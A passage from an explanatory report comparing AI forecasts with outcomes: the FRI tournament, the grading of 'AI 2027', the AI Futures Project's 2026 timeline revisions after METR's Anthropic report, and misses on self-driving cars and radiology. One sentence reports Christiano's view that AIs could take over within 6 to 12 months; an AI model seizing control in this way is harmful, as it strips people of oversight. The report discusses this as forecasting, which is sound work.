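Luck mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

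Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. But he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for other bets, including ones where Yudkowsky would be the more sceptical, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

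### What panels of forecasters expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened in AI:

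| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same superforecasters and experts expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

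On the 38 settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so being right about a benchmark is weak evidence that someone is right about superintelligence.

Other panels made similar mistakes about benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, tracked between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, and only the AI experts had improved by the second year. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark scores, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no bias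 in either direction.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close to the actual results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the forecasters expected a top score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%.

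The largest errors were about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Alpöge's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

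As late as November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is a chance of about 6% in any one year, but it happened within a year of the report.

These errors are strong evidence against the view that AI would need decades of further work to do original mathematics. But AI companies were also running more experiments and training on far more scored attempts than before, so the errors don't show that better thinking replaced experiments.

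### The milestones of "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but the date by which each of them gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as forecast. With data up to July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, a milestone set for one year after publication would take 16 months.

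| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Value of the leading AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The scenario also described AI agents in mid-2025 that could order a burrito but struggled to find many users, which was about right.

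Two of its authors graded it, and some grades depend on their choices. For example, progress on METR's time horizon was either 4% faster than predicted or 34% slower, depending on whether they used a corrected curve or the one they first published, which contained an error. Still, a forecast that many people thought absurdly fast came much closer than the survey's estimate of 2054.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had also published a five-year forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got most of it right. He expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so the assessment is not independent.

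### Fast change that came late

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Waymo's public service took eight years. In 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Hospitals still train radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) classes his forecast as a miss.

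By September 2026 the same site had graded five prominent forecasts, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. Three of the four misses were forecasts by company leaders about digital work or general ability. They predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

In March 2025, Amodei gave his prediction about code three to six months to come true. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, so even inside one AI company the prediction took more than twice as long as he expected. That error is larger than Brin's in proportion to the time forecast, but the delay was months instead of years, which matters more to the question of whether AI progress will take decades. Todd estimates that developments AI company leaders expected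 in six months have generally taken six to eighteen months.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new ways of estimating that date. By then the forecasts had again moved earlier, but only slightly.

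In November the group made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means, roughly, that an AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

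METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. According to its figures, Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace and would be moving at 1.2 times that old pace without AI's help, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. *AI 2027* had predicted that AI would not help this much until about five months later.

The group tried several ways of working out what this implies:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
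- Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

Most of these dates are in 2027, but several rely on METR's estimate, so they are not independent. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a surprise could mean the model was wrong or METR's guess is too high. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and says it may have made some modelling errors.

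Others have changed their minds too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. But many people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Anthropic has made an even earlier prediction, powerful AI by early 2027, and that deadline is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

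### Forecasts of slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because organisations must learn to use it by trial and error. Large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, but this is weak evidence for their view, because Todd and most other forecasters didn't expect such effects by now either.

Naam made a more recent sceptical forecast in September 2026, though he gave no date for AGI. He pointed to the growing resources each improvement requires and to the lack of runaway acceleration in AI progress. METR's report on Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, makes his case harder to defend, but it doesn't refute him, because a single doubling is not runaway acceleration.

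### Whether errors follow the cost of feedback

If people tend to underestimate how much cheap feedback speeds up progress, their forecasts should be too slow for digital domains and too fast for physical ones. The cases so far give this pattern some support:

| Subject of the forecast | Cost of feedback | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks and Olympiad gold | low | too slow |
| A famous open problem in mathematics | low | too slow |
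| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | low | too fast |
| AI writing 90% of code | low | too fast |
| Self-driving cars | high | too fast |
| Replacing radiologists | high | too fast |
| Green hydrogen and carbon capture | high | too fast |
| Solar power and batteries | high | too slow |

Only five of the eight rows fit. The last row is included because Naam predicted the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people expected it. It is also debatable whether feedback was hard to get there, since manufacturers can learn from every batch of panels.

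The rows are not independent either. Rapid improvement in language models caused all the errors in the first two, so those errors may amount to a single surprise. People also remember striking failures such as Hinton's better than forecasts that were nearly right.

A forecast's accuracy may depend as much on who made it as on the domain. Company leaders, who had products to sell, were too optimistic about self-driving cars and AI-written code. Forecasts that underestimated AI usually came from panels of outsiders.

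The 2022 tournament avoids that problem because the same people underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. It is the best evidence for the pattern, but it rests on only four AI results and two climate technologies, and progress in those technologies depends on politics and subsidies as well as the cost of testing. More of the tournament's questions on both subjects will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
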